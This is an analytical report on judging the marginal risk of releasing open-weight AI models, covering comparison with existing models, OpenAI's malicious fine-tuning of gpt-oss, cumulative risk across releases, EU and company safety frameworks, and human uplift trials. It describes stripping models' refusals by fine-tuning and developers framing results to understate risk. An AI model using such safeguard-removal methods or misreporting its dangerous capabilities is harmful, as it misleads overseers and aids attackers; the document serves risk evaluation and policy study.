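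Cohere did give a reason for leaving out self-copying and other autonomy risks. It said the research on them was immature and often lacked clear threat models. It scored 10%. The passage that Stelling and colleagues quote cites no specific study or expert, and the same complaint would justify leaving out almost any new danger.

A rater can apply the same standard to a release document. If the document doesn't mention a major threat, the rater can't tell whether the developer considered it, and should give no credit for that threat. A stated reason for leaving out a threat deserves some credit because other people can check it. It deserves full credit if it names the step that the model can't help with and cites a test that shows this. The reason can be short. For a model that only transcribes speech, about a sentence on biological weapons is enough. A developer that relies on Tse and colleagues'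 reason for leaving out loss of control deserves partial credit. That reason is explicit and open to revision, but it concerns open-weight models in general, not whether the developer's own model can copy itself.

The rater should also check whether the conclusion covers threats that the assessment omitted. A developer that has examined only biological and cyber threats can claim that its model adds little risk of those two kinds, but it can't claim that "this release adds little risk", because that includes threats it hasn't examined.

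## Comparing the model with open models already available

After identifying a specific threat, the developer has to test how much more the new model helps someone carry out that threat than the open-weight models people can already download. The same model can look harmless or alarming depending on how the developer sets up this comparison.

### Setting up a fair comparison

The comparison involves five choices:

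1. *The reference set.* It should contain the strongest open-weight models that people can download on the release date, including copies that others have improved. If a stronger model comes out during testing, the developer should add it.
2. *The tests.* They should measure the step that now stops the attacker, and they have to separate the models. If every model gets full marks, or every model gets zero, the test can't show which is more capable.
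3. *Elicitation.* Every model should get the same tools, the same number of attempts and the same effort to remove its safeguards. A developer that fine-tunes its own model for the task should fine-tune the others too.
4. *The strongest reference in each domain.* The best open model for biology may not be the best one for hacking.
5. *The meaning of the gap.* The developer should say how large a gain would matter for this threat, and whether the tests are precise enough to detect it.

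Suppose a developer is about to publish model N. Model A is the strongest open-weight model already available, and model B is a year old. The table shows the percentage of test problems each model solves, using invented figures.

| | Virology | Hacking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, as released | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| N, safeguards removed, no web browser | 45 | 50 | 47.5 |
| N, safeguards removed, with browser | 60 | 50 | 55 |
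| A, safeguards removed, with browser | 40 | 70 | 55 |
| B, safeguards removed, with browser | 30 | 35 | 32.5 |

In a fair comparison, N and A both have a browser and no safeguards. Under those conditions, N solves 20 more virology problems in every 100 than A does, so its release would increase the virology capability that people can download. It would add nothing in hacking, where A is already better.

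The developer could hide the virology gain by averaging the two subjects, since both models average 55%. It could also test N as released, count the refusals as failures and report that N is 30 points behind A. Or it could give a browser to A but not to N, which would shrink the gap to 5 points.

Comparing N with the older model B instead exaggerates the gain, at 30 points. But an old reference set can also make a model look harmless if the test is too easy. If N and B both solve 95% of a simple quiz, the developer can truthfully call N "comparable to existing open models", even if N is far better at harder problems.

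Averages hide differences in real tests too. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.AI released in June 2026. CAISI found its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025, but its cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, a closed model from February 2026. Someone who relied on the overall figure would have thought GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities were two months further behind than they were. In its full report, CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber when it came out, which made it the natural reference for the next release.

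Treating a refusal as evidence that a model can't do a task is a bigger mistake with larger models. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues removed the safeguards from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of many sizes. The models' dangerous capabilities rose substantially, and more so in the larger models. Models also differ in how readily they refuse. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks that the safety organisation SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A new model that refused most of those tasks would look weaker than GLM-5.2 even if it could do all of them better.

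A developer can also report only a comparison with closed models. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI made its model Kimi K3 available online, with the weights due up to 11 days later. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British and American government institutes, found Kimi K3 significantly below the most recent frontier models on preliminary cyber tests. One test, ExploitBench, grades progress towards turning a software flaw into a working attack. TechInformed reported that Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. On 41 tasks involving Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, running code of the attacker's choice, while the strongest comparison models reached it on an average of 20.

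In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for US frontier models, but Forkast reports that it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The security firm Irregular also found it much more reliable than GLM-5.2 at long attacks. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GLM-5.2 had often stalled after an early break-in and solved nothing in one of the firm's test suites. The description of Kimi K3 as "well below the frontier" was therefore correct, but its release would still give attackers a better model than any they could download before.

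Reference sets go out of date quickly. On cyber tasks, the leading open models of mid-2026 performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Through most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months. The Decoder reports that the institute tested models on 70 short tasks that each need a particular skill, and on simulated networks where the model has to carry out an attack by itself.

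### How OpenAI retrained gpt-oss for harm

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. Later open-weight models have far surpassed both, so their scores no longer show how capable the available open models are. But the study OpenAI published with them is still one of the most detailed examples of how to compare a new model with existing open ones.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) note in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers of earlier open models had reported how often the released model refused unsafe requests, although an attacker can train those refusals away. OpenAI therefore acted as an attacker might, further training gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and then tested the results. Wallace and colleagues call this malicious fine-tuning, a form of adversarial fine-tuning.

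OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good data and at least $1 million to spend on computing, who could retrain gpt-oss but couldn't build a model as good from scratch. They retrained gpt-oss mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward.

OpenAI first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them. The model's general abilities did not decline.

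For biology, OpenAI then trained the model to search the web while it reasoned, because browsing had greatly improved earlier models' scores on such tests. The training data included public biology questions and private material made with experts. Early experiments showed that the model was furthest from human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so OpenAI had o3, another of its models, insert errors into procedures from the internet and trained gpt-oss to find them.

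For hacking, the model practised on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which a player breaks into a program or decodes a file to find hidden text. It had a computer terminal with standard hacking tools and a browser that blocked websites containing the answers.

OpenAI also tracks a third danger, AI that speeds up AI research. It did not fine-tune gpt-oss to test for this because it judged that the model was far from dangerous in this area and that a little more training was unlikely to change that.

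### Biology: other open models came close on most tests

Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed model whose refusals they had also removed. They present their main results in charts, and Papernotes' summary of the study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, lists the scores as percentages. The last column gives OpenAI's baselines for human experts.

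| Test | gpt-oss before fine-tuning | gpt-oss fine-tuned for biology | Best of the three open models | o3 | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little-known practical knowledge | 68.0 | 75.7 | 74.6 (Kimi K2) | 76.9 | 80 |
| Long answers about creating a biological threat | 0.0 | 71.5 | 76.8 (Qwen3) | 72.0 | 20 |
| ProtocolQA: errors in published lab procedures | 26.5 | 28.2 | 23.8 (DeepSeek) | 39.2 | 54 |
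| TroubleshootingBench: errors in unpublished lab procedures | 23.0 | 25.7 | 18.4 (DeepSeek) | 32.2 | 36.4 |

One comparison in the first row is uncertain. Wallace and colleagues write that the fine-tuned model beat o3 by a point on practical knowledge, but o3 scores higher both in these figures and in OpenAI's own model card.

The zero in the second row is entirely due to refusals. After OpenAI trained the model not to refuse, but before it added browsing or biology data, the same model scored 62.5%. A developer that tested only the released version could have reported that gpt-oss contained no information about making biological weapons.

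Each of the three open models scored highest of the three on at least one test, so comparing gpt-oss with only one of them would not have been enough. On the first two tests, the best open model matched or beat the fine-tuned gpt-oss. On ProtocolQA, gpt-oss led by about 4 points. On TroubleshootingBench it led by about 7, and the lead was statistically significant even for the version without fine-tuning. Biologists wrote that test from procedures they had used themselves and that are not online, so it is the closest of the four to hands-on laboratory work. If a lack of practical skill stops most would-be attackers, gpt-oss had its clearest lead in the area that mattered most, although it still scored well below the experts.

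The comparison was unequal because Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other open models or give them a browser, though they did use prompts designed to get past refusals. This probably made gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was, so it doesn't weaken OpenAI's conclusion that the advance was small. But it leaves the size of the advance unknown.

Wallace and colleagues also tested Perplexity Deep Research, which apparently combines DeepSeek R1 with web search and so gives an idea of how much a browser matters. On a set of questions that only a few specialists could answer, DeepSeek scored 26.7% without a browser and the Perplexity version scored 43.1%, by Papernotes' figures. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored 47.9%, about 21 points above DeepSeek without a browser but only about 5 above the Perplexity version.

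That set was one of four from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. Wallace and colleagues report that their worst-case versions of gpt-oss beat the browsing DeepSeek by 3 to 5 points on average across SecureBio's tests. Papernotes' figures show an average lead of that size only when the virology test is excluded. On that test, the browsing DeepSeek scored 44.8% and the version of gpt-oss trained on extra biology data scored 36.4%. If the figures are right, an existing open model was clearly better at virology, which the reported average doesn't show.

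The reference set also changed during the study. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that the company first used mainly DeepSeek, then added Qwen3 and Kimi K2 when they came out. SecureBio had already finished its tests, so they didn't include the new models. OpenAI says these two models were so capable that gpt-oss no longer moved the frontier significantly. If OpenAI had released gpt-oss a few weeks earlier, it would have looked like a larger step. Updating the set was still correct, because marginal risk depends on what people can download on the day of release.

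OpenAI describes the result in two ways. In the model card's introduction, it writes that on most tests the ordinary version of at least one other open model scored near the *fine-tuned* gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues make a weaker claim, that another open model scored at or near the *released* gpt-oss without a browser. An attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss, so the stronger claim is the one that matters for risk. In the table above, it clearly holds for two of the four tests, and for a third only if a 4-point lead counts as near.

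### Hacking: no open model in the comparison

Fine-tuning hardly improved gpt-oss at hacking. On professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, the fine-tuned model scored 3 percentage points below o3, and its improvement over the original was within the margin of error. OpenAI also tested the models in five simulated networks, where they had to carry out a whole attack, and none succeeded without hints.

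Wallace and colleagues can partly explain why training helped so little. The original model never refused these tasks, so removing refusals made no difference. The fine-tuned model did not use its browser in 74% of attempts, and browsing produced something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from weaknesses in general skills, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a good approach too soon, and gpt-oss had already had a lot of training in those skills.

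They also tried other methods, such as training on a stronger model's successful solutions and having gpt-oss choose the best of several possible next moves. None added more than 4 percentage points. Repeated attempts would work eventually, but they estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching public code for flaws on their own computer might be able to make that many, but an intruder on a live network would probably have to make far fewer to avoid being noticed.

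The comparison with other models was much more limited for hacking than for biology. Wallace and colleagues used o3 as their only reference and tested no other open-weight model, because even the most capable models released by then were well below OpenAI's danger level for cyber. That is a reason to worry less about gpt-oss, but it doesn't show whether gpt-oss was better at hacking than DeepSeek, Qwen3 or Kimi K2. The simulated networks couldn't have shown this either, because even o3 scored zero on them, so they couldn't distinguish the models.

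Wallace and colleagues' abstract and OpenAI's model card compare gpt-oss with other open models only on biology. But when Wallace and colleagues discuss the limits of their biology and cyber estimates, they conclude that the marginal risk of the release is small, partly because of how gpt-oss compares with existing open models. They had no such comparison for hacking. They could still defend the conclusion for the most serious attacks, since gpt-oss failed at complete attacks and marginal risk can't exceed absolute risk. The study provides little evidence for the conclusion on lesser crimes, such as writing malware for a scam.

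### What OpenAI's two arguments establish

OpenAI made two arguments about gpt-oss. The first was that even after adversarial fine-tuning, the model stayed below an absolute capability threshold that OpenAI calls "High". In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally weaker than o3. For the second argument, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open models, but only in biology.

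If the first argument is correct, a skilled attacker could not turn gpt-oss into something that OpenAI considers severely dangerous. The marginal risk could still be substantial, because a model below High can be much better than any other model available for download. The argument also depends on where OpenAI sets the High threshold, and OpenAI has not published the scores that would put a model above it.

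METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, pressed OpenAI on this point. It reviewed the fine-tuning method before the release, under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over what METR published. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted 9. In one of the most urgent, METR asked OpenAI to report how many failures were due to refusals and how many to a lack of ability, and OpenAI did so. In another, METR asked for clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not tell METR what they were.

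The missing criteria matter because o3 was close to the High threshold. METR points out that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on all of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests except ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can correct laboratory procedures. The claim that gpt-oss was safely below High may therefore depend heavily on its weakness at that task.

METR's review was narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out in 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider attackers with more resources than the study assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that extensively retrains the model for its own purposes and then publishes the improved weights. An attacker could download these weights without spending anything on training.

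The second argument shows that the release made little difference to what people could download for biology. That alone can't justify the release, because the existing models may also be unsafe, as NTIA warned.

The two arguments are stronger together because each covers a weakness in the other. If OpenAI set its risk threshold too high, the release still gave attackers little they couldn't already get from DeepSeek, Qwen3 or Kimi K2. If gpt-oss was further ahead of those models than it seemed, it was still weaker than o3. But the arguments rely on largely the same biology tests, most of which use harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous work. If those tests don't measure what an attacker needs, both arguments fail. Wallace and colleagues want developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of small advances could eventually make open models dangerous.

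### A stronger conclusion in the 2026 abstract

The 2025 version's abstract ends with the statement that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model". The study later appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, as *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2026). That version's abstract ends instead with the statement that the results "led us to believe" that the release does only limited "net new harm".

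The two abstracts summarise the findings in the same words, but the researchers draw different conclusions from them. The 2025 sentence explains how OpenAI used the study, and it could be true even if the release turned out to do a lot of harm. The 2026 sentence is a claim about harm, softened by "led us to believe", and later evidence could show that it was wrong.

A claim that others can check is more useful to a rater but needs more support. The study measured test scores, which are only indirect evidence of harm. It covered two kinds of danger and compared gpt-oss with other open models on only one of them. The phrase "net new harm" is not limited to test scores or to those dangers. The full 2025 paper contained a similar conclusion, that the marginal risk was small, but followed it with a warning that the results were noisy. The 2026 abstract omits that warning. A rater should grade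 the conclusion the evidence supports, which is that gpt-oss probably added little to the biological capabilities of open models and was not capable enough for serious cyberattacks.

### Why equal scores can mean unequal risk

Wallace and colleagues treated test scores as the only thing that determines how much risk a model adds, and listed this among the study's limitations. Two models with equal scores can differ in who can use them and for what purposes.

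The clearest advantage of gpt-oss over existing open models is that it runs on modest hardware. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, quoted by Willison (2025), ranked gpt-oss-120b below DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 in general intelligence but found it the most intelligent model that could run on a single H100, a type of data-centre chip. The smaller gpt-oss-20b needs as little as 16 gigabytes of memory, which an ordinary computer can have. By contrast, Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, more than 20 times as much space as those of gpt-oss-120b. For an attacker with money for a cluster of chips, gpt-oss added little to DeepSeek and Qwen3. But an attacker with one chip or one laptop could not easily have run those larger models, so the fair comparison for that person is with the best existing model that fits on the same machine. OpenAI's comparison did not include such a model.

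The cost of running a model matters most for crimes that depend on making many attempts. On a cyber test by Vals AI, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 73.69% at a listed cost of $0.11, and GLM 5.3 scored 72.08% at $2.69. On the same budget, a criminal could make about 24 times as many attempts with the cheaper model.

Models also differ in how easy they are to fine-tune and how often they make mistakes. Without a browser, gpt-oss-120b gave wrong answers to 78% of the questions in one test of factual knowledge. A novice following laboratory instructions may be less likely than an expert to catch such errors, so the model could be less useful to a novice than would be expected from its biology scores.

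A model may also accept kinds of input that the tests leave out. gpt-oss handles only text, and OpenAI notes that this limits its usefulness for laboratory work that requires vision. SecureBio's virology test originally included images from experiments, but Wallace and colleagues used only the 101 questions that didn't need them. A new model that scored the same as gpt-oss on those questions but could also interpret a photograph of a failed experiment would help an attacker more. A developer that adds image input therefore needs to test it, even if the text scores haven't changed.

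The licence has a less direct effect, because criminals will ignore its terms and only companies will follow them. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone modify the model and sell the result. More businesses are likely to host and adapt a model on these terms than one that restricts commercial use. Their adaptations can make the model cheaper to run or better at a specialised task, and attackers can download the improved versions too.

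## How small increases add up when the baseline moves

Each open-weight release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a developer can compare its model fairly with the strongest open-weight models and still miss a growing danger. Many small increases in risk can add up to a large one that no developer reports.

### Ten releases that all pass

Suppose a rule lets developers publish a model's weights if the model scores no more than 5 points above the strongest open-weight model on a test of dangerous biology skills. The strongest open model now scores 20 out of 100. Over the next few years, developers publish ten more models, each scoring 3 points higher than the last.

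| Release | Score | Gain over the previous model | Gain over the starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 26 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 | 38 | 3 | 18 |
| 7 | 41 | 3 | 21 |
| 10 | 50 | 3 | 30 |

Every release passes, yet the score of the best downloadable model has risen from 20 to 50. The rule would have blocked the 50-point model if a developer had tried to publish it at the start.

The individual steps may not show up in the results. On a test of 100 questions, chance can easily produce a 3-point difference between two models, so all ten developers could truthfully report "no significant difference". Only someone who compared the tenth model with the starting point would see the rise.

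Risk can also grow faster than scores. Suppose an attack has three steps and the test score equals the attacker's percent chance of completing each one. At a score of 20, the chance of completing all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. At 50 it is 12.5%, almost 16 times as high. The first release adds 0.4 percentage points to that chance and the tenth adds 2.1, although each raises the score by 3 points.

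The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* calls this a "boiling frog" scenario, after the fable of a frog that doesn't notice its water slowly heating. It warns that the process could end in the release of an unacceptably dangerous technology without anyone intending that outcome.

### How the increase drops out of the documents

Suppose two companies, A and B, take turns publishing the ten models, and each cites the other's latest release as the baseline. Each company adds 15 points over the series but never reports an increase of more than 3. Each company's releases also help the other's models pass. For example, B's first model scores 26, which is 6 points above the original baseline and would have failed the rule if A had not just published a model that scored 23.

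Releases that come close together cause a different problem. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 20, and companies A and B each have a 28-point model ready. Either model would fail the rule. But A expects B to publish within days, so it includes B's model in the baseline and reports a gain of zero. B does the same. Both publish, and the best available score rises by 8 points.

A developer can avoid this mistake by counting only weights people can already download. Expected releases may come late or not at all, and Özcan and colleagues note that OpenAI delayed its open-weight model in 2025 over safety concerns. Under this rule, the first company to publish must report the full 8 points, while a company that waits a day can report zero. That gives each company a reason to let the other go first, but the increase still appears in at least one document.

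### When "people can already download one" is a good defence

A developer can't undo another developer's release. If an equivalent model is already available, an attacker who can't get the new one will use that one instead. Withholding the new model then prevents little harm and deprives legitimate users of its benefits. Tse and colleagues accept this argument when a model only reproduces capabilities that are already cheap and easy to get.

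Özcan and colleagues give an example of how little one company's caution may achieve. Anthropic, which doesn't publish its models' weights, warned in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with CBRN weapons. By July, DeepSeek's updated open-weight R1 was outscoring Opus 4 on combined benchmarks. Those benchmarks didn't measure help with weapons, so the example doesn't establish that R1 was equally dangerous.

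The defence holds when an attacker pursuing the particular threat could use either model about equally well, with safeguards removed from both, and could get and run either one at a similar cost. It fails if the new model is much cheaper to run or can get an attacker past a step that the old one couldn't.

The marginal risk of a new model also depends on how easily people can still get the older one. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) quotes the reporter Tony Peng's view that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so a US ban would stop only law-abiding users. MacCarthy replies that most people get models through sites such as Hugging Face or run them on large cloud services, and US law can reach both. Like a takedown, a ban would mainly deter casual users. If governments restricted a dangerous model, a new equivalent on the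 main download sites would make the capability easy to get again.

Even at its strongest, the defence covers only what people could already download. In the example of ten releases, it excuses the first developer for the existing 20 points but not for the 3 that developer added. It also leaves out the effect on the next developer, who can now publish a more capable model under the same rule. Each developer may be right that withholding its own model would make little difference, but together they raised the score by 30 points.

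### Testing four remedies

One remedy is to measure every release against what was available on a fixed date. In the example, a 5-point limit measured from the starting model would stop the second release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes a baseline of this kind. One of its thresholds is whether a model could replace the world-leading specialists a team would otherwise need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. A footnote explains "otherwise" with the example of a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, so later models can't make a new model's contribution look smaller.

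A fixed date works better for measuring the total change than for deciding on a single release. After the tenth release, an eleventh model scoring 45 would be 25 points above the anchor, even though people could already download a higher-scoring one. A developer could also pick a recent date to make the increase look small, so the date has to be the same for everyone.

An absolute ceiling would limit the total directly. With a ceiling of 40 points, the first six releases would pass and the seventh, at 41, would not. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that companies or regulators have to set a stable level of tolerable risk before comparing marginal risks. But if one developer publishes the 41-point model anyway, the others must either keep to the ceiling and withhold models that would now add little risk, or abandon it and let the least careful developer set the limit for everyone.

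Developers could also report the cumulative gain beside the marginal one. The seventh developer in the example would report "3 points over the previous model, 21 over the starting point". This would not stop any release, but it would let readers see the total. Cumulative gains are easier to measure for open-weight models than for closed ones, because outsiders can keep the old weights and run new tests on them. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review cumulative trends in capability and consider whether the threshold for release should change.

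The remaining remedy is to accept only properly assessed models as references. If someone published the fourth model, at 32 points, without an assessment, the fifth developer would have to compare its 35-point model with the third, at 29. The gain would be 6 points, and the model would fail. This rule removes the advantage of following a careless competitor, but it makes the measure of marginal risk less accurate, because attackers can download the unassessed model too. It also can't prevent a gradual rise if every developer assesses its model and finds a 3-point gain acceptable.

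### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU Code

The EU included a version of that last remedy in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can choose to follow to meet their duties under the AI Act. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published in July 2025, covers severe risks such as CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. According to the European Commission, it concerns only the small number of companies with the most advanced models.

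The chapter reduces a company's obligations if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The company makes this comparison separately for each risk. A reference model has to meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the chapter came out, or its developer has completed the chapter's full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent a report to the EU's AI Office.
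- The company citing it knows enough about its design, capabilities and safeguards.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

The new model must not create a materially different way for the harm to happen. It also must not score higher on tests of general or risk-related capabilities, apart from a negligible margin of error. But the company may disregard "minor increases in capabilities" that do not materially increase the risk. It must leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge of the reference model.

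These conditions make it hard for a company to justify a release by pointing to a competitor's model. The chapter presumes that a company knows enough about its own models, but it presumes this about another company's model only if the company has everything it would need to assess that model fully. Downloading the weights is unlikely to be enough, since most open-weight developers keep their training data and code private. A competitor's planned release would be even harder to use as a baseline.

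The provision on minor increases could let risk build up from one model to the next. The conditions don't require a company to compare each new model with the original reference. Once a model has been accepted as similarly safe and gone through the assessment, the company could arguably use it as the reference for the next one. Models that predate the chapter can also serve as references, even if they never met its standards.

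A separate absolute test limits this problem. Every company has to define measurable levels of capability for each of the main risks, including at least one that its model has not reached. It may release the model only if it judges the overall risk acceptable. Both requirements still apply to a model with "similarly safe" status. But the company sets the levels itself, and the status lets it skip independent outside testing for that risk.

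The "similarly safe" status also makes the comparison harder for outsiders to check. A company has to justify the status to the AI Office, but it doesn't have to publish a summary of its report on the model. Risk could therefore rise through a series of small increases while raters have few public documents to compare.

If a reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. The company could restrict access to a closed model in the meantime, but people will already have copies of an open-weight one.

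Another provision uses a moving baseline with no assessment condition. Companies normally have to protect their models' weights from theft, but a model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This makes sense for theft, because a thief gains little by stealing a model that is worse than a free one. But each stronger open-weight release lets companies drop this protection for more models, whether or not anyone has assessed the new release. The exemption also refers only to "capabilities", so it is unclear whether it covers a model that is weaker overall but better at, for example, virology.

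### Clauses about competitors in safety frameworks

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with "High" capability, or the more dangerous "Critical" level, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm this rigorously, and the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The company must also announce the change, remain more protective than the competitor and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared.

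The conditions offer less protection if the competitor's model is open-weight. Users can remove that model's safeguards, so almost any working safeguard on a closed model would be "more protective". Under the other condition, overall risk is compared with a baseline that has just risen, so successive adjustments could each satisfy it and still add up to a large increase in risk.

Other companies' models can also affect OpenAI's decisions outside this clause. OpenAI's internal safety group considers the baseline risk from competitors' models that have crossed the same thresholds when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but its duty to announce an adjustment doesn't cover these decisions.

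OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the framework to class the Astra model as Critical for cybersecurity, and linked to the April 2025 update.

Anthropic's policy has changed more. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces the policy's competitor clause to the first version, from 2023, which allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The broader second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the third version, stresses in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had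 always reserved the right to revise its commitments if others did not make similar ones.

Before the third version, from February 2026, Anthropic began with strict commitments that it could relax. It now begins with more modest commitments that apply whatever others do, and will adopt some stricter ones only if it is confident that its competitors are doing the same. Version 3.4, in effect since July 2026, keeps this structure. The company argues that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Competitors can also raise Anthropic's standards, because it has promised to make a significant effort to match their safeguards when those are more effective at a similar cost.

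Williams and Freund prefer this openness to a strict promise with an escape clause. They write that a company wanting to use such a clause has an incentive to argue that the marginal increase in risk is small even when it isn't. An open-weight developer has the same incentive if it is allowed to publish a model only when the marginal risk is low.

Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint board members, must approve the risk report if a decision to go ahead rests partly on marginal risk. These reports cover overall as well as marginal risk, so the company could state that the total danger from AI was unacceptably high and still release its model. Williams and Freund doubt that such a statement would prompt as strong a public or government response as a pause would.

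## Comparing the model with what people can do without AI

Comparing a new model with other models shows whether it is more dangerous than they are, but not whether any of them makes it easier to cause harm. Suppose a new model and the best existing open-weight model both score 60% on a biology test. Both might be useless to an attacker in a laboratory, or both might help attackers succeed where they would otherwise have failed. To find out which, testers need to know what people can do without AI.

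This non-AI baseline also stays put when someone publishes a stronger model, so it reveals increases that came in small steps.

### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people who resemble the attacker in the threat model and randomly assign them to two groups. Both groups can use the internet, but only one can also use AI. Everyone attempts the same task, and the graders don't know who could use AI. Without random assignment, the people who chose to use AI might also be the most motivated or skilled, and the researchers couldn't tell whether AI had made the difference.

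Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they set a safe task that needs similar skills, such as producing a harmless virus. They can measure the volunteers' success rate, speed, or quality of work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a small pilot, argues that the choice of measure should follow from an explicit threat model. For example, saving a week matters little to an attacker who has a year, but a lot to one the police might find within days. For an open-weight model, the group using AI should also get a copy without safeguards.

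Two formulas express the result:

*absolute uplift = success rate with AI − success rate without AI*

*relative uplift = success rate with AI ÷ success rate without AI*

If 4 people in 100 succeed without AI and 12 in 100 with it, the absolute uplift is 8 percentage points and the relative uplift is 3. If the figures are 60 and 68, the absolute uplift is still 8 points, but the relative uplift is only 1.13.

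Absolute uplift shows how many more attempts would succeed. If 50 people attempted the actual task, an uplift of 8 percentage points would mean four more successes. Relative uplift can't show this without the starting rate, because tripling a one-in-a-million chance still leaves it tiny. A release document should give the success rates both with the model and without AI, so that readers can calculate either kind of uplift.

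Some reports use a third measure, the odds ratio, which is easy to mistake for relative uplift. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer and reported that those with AI were 4.16 times more accurate. That figure is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The effect was still large, with accuracy rising from about 5% to just over 17%, a relative uplift of about 3.4 and an absolute uplift of about 12 points.

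Developers also differ in what they mean by "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that OpenAI has used the word for improvements from one model version to the next. Such a figure doesn't show what a person could do without AI.

### Two studies of attack planning from 2024

The research organisation RAND asked 15 teams to plan a biological attack and randomly chose which teams could use a language model as well as the internet. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the viability of the plans did not differ significantly, and that the models dated from the summer of 2023. OpenAI ran a similar comparison with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Those who could use GPT-4 gave slightly more accurate and complete answers,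 but the difference was not significant.

Kapoor and colleagues cited both studies in February 2024 and added that a lack of information might not be what stops most attackers. The results have little bearing on a release today, because the models tested are long out of date and no participant had to carry out a plan. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

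### The laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published test of whether AI helps novices do the physical work. The test ran from June to August 2025 in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, helped fund it, but the funders had no authority over the design.

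The 153 participants had very little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and worked alone on five tasks, which together model how someone would build a virus from its genetic sequence:

- measuring small amounts of liquid with a pipette
- keeping human cells alive and growing
- assembling pieces of DNA
- producing a harmless virus in cells
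- measuring an amount of RNA

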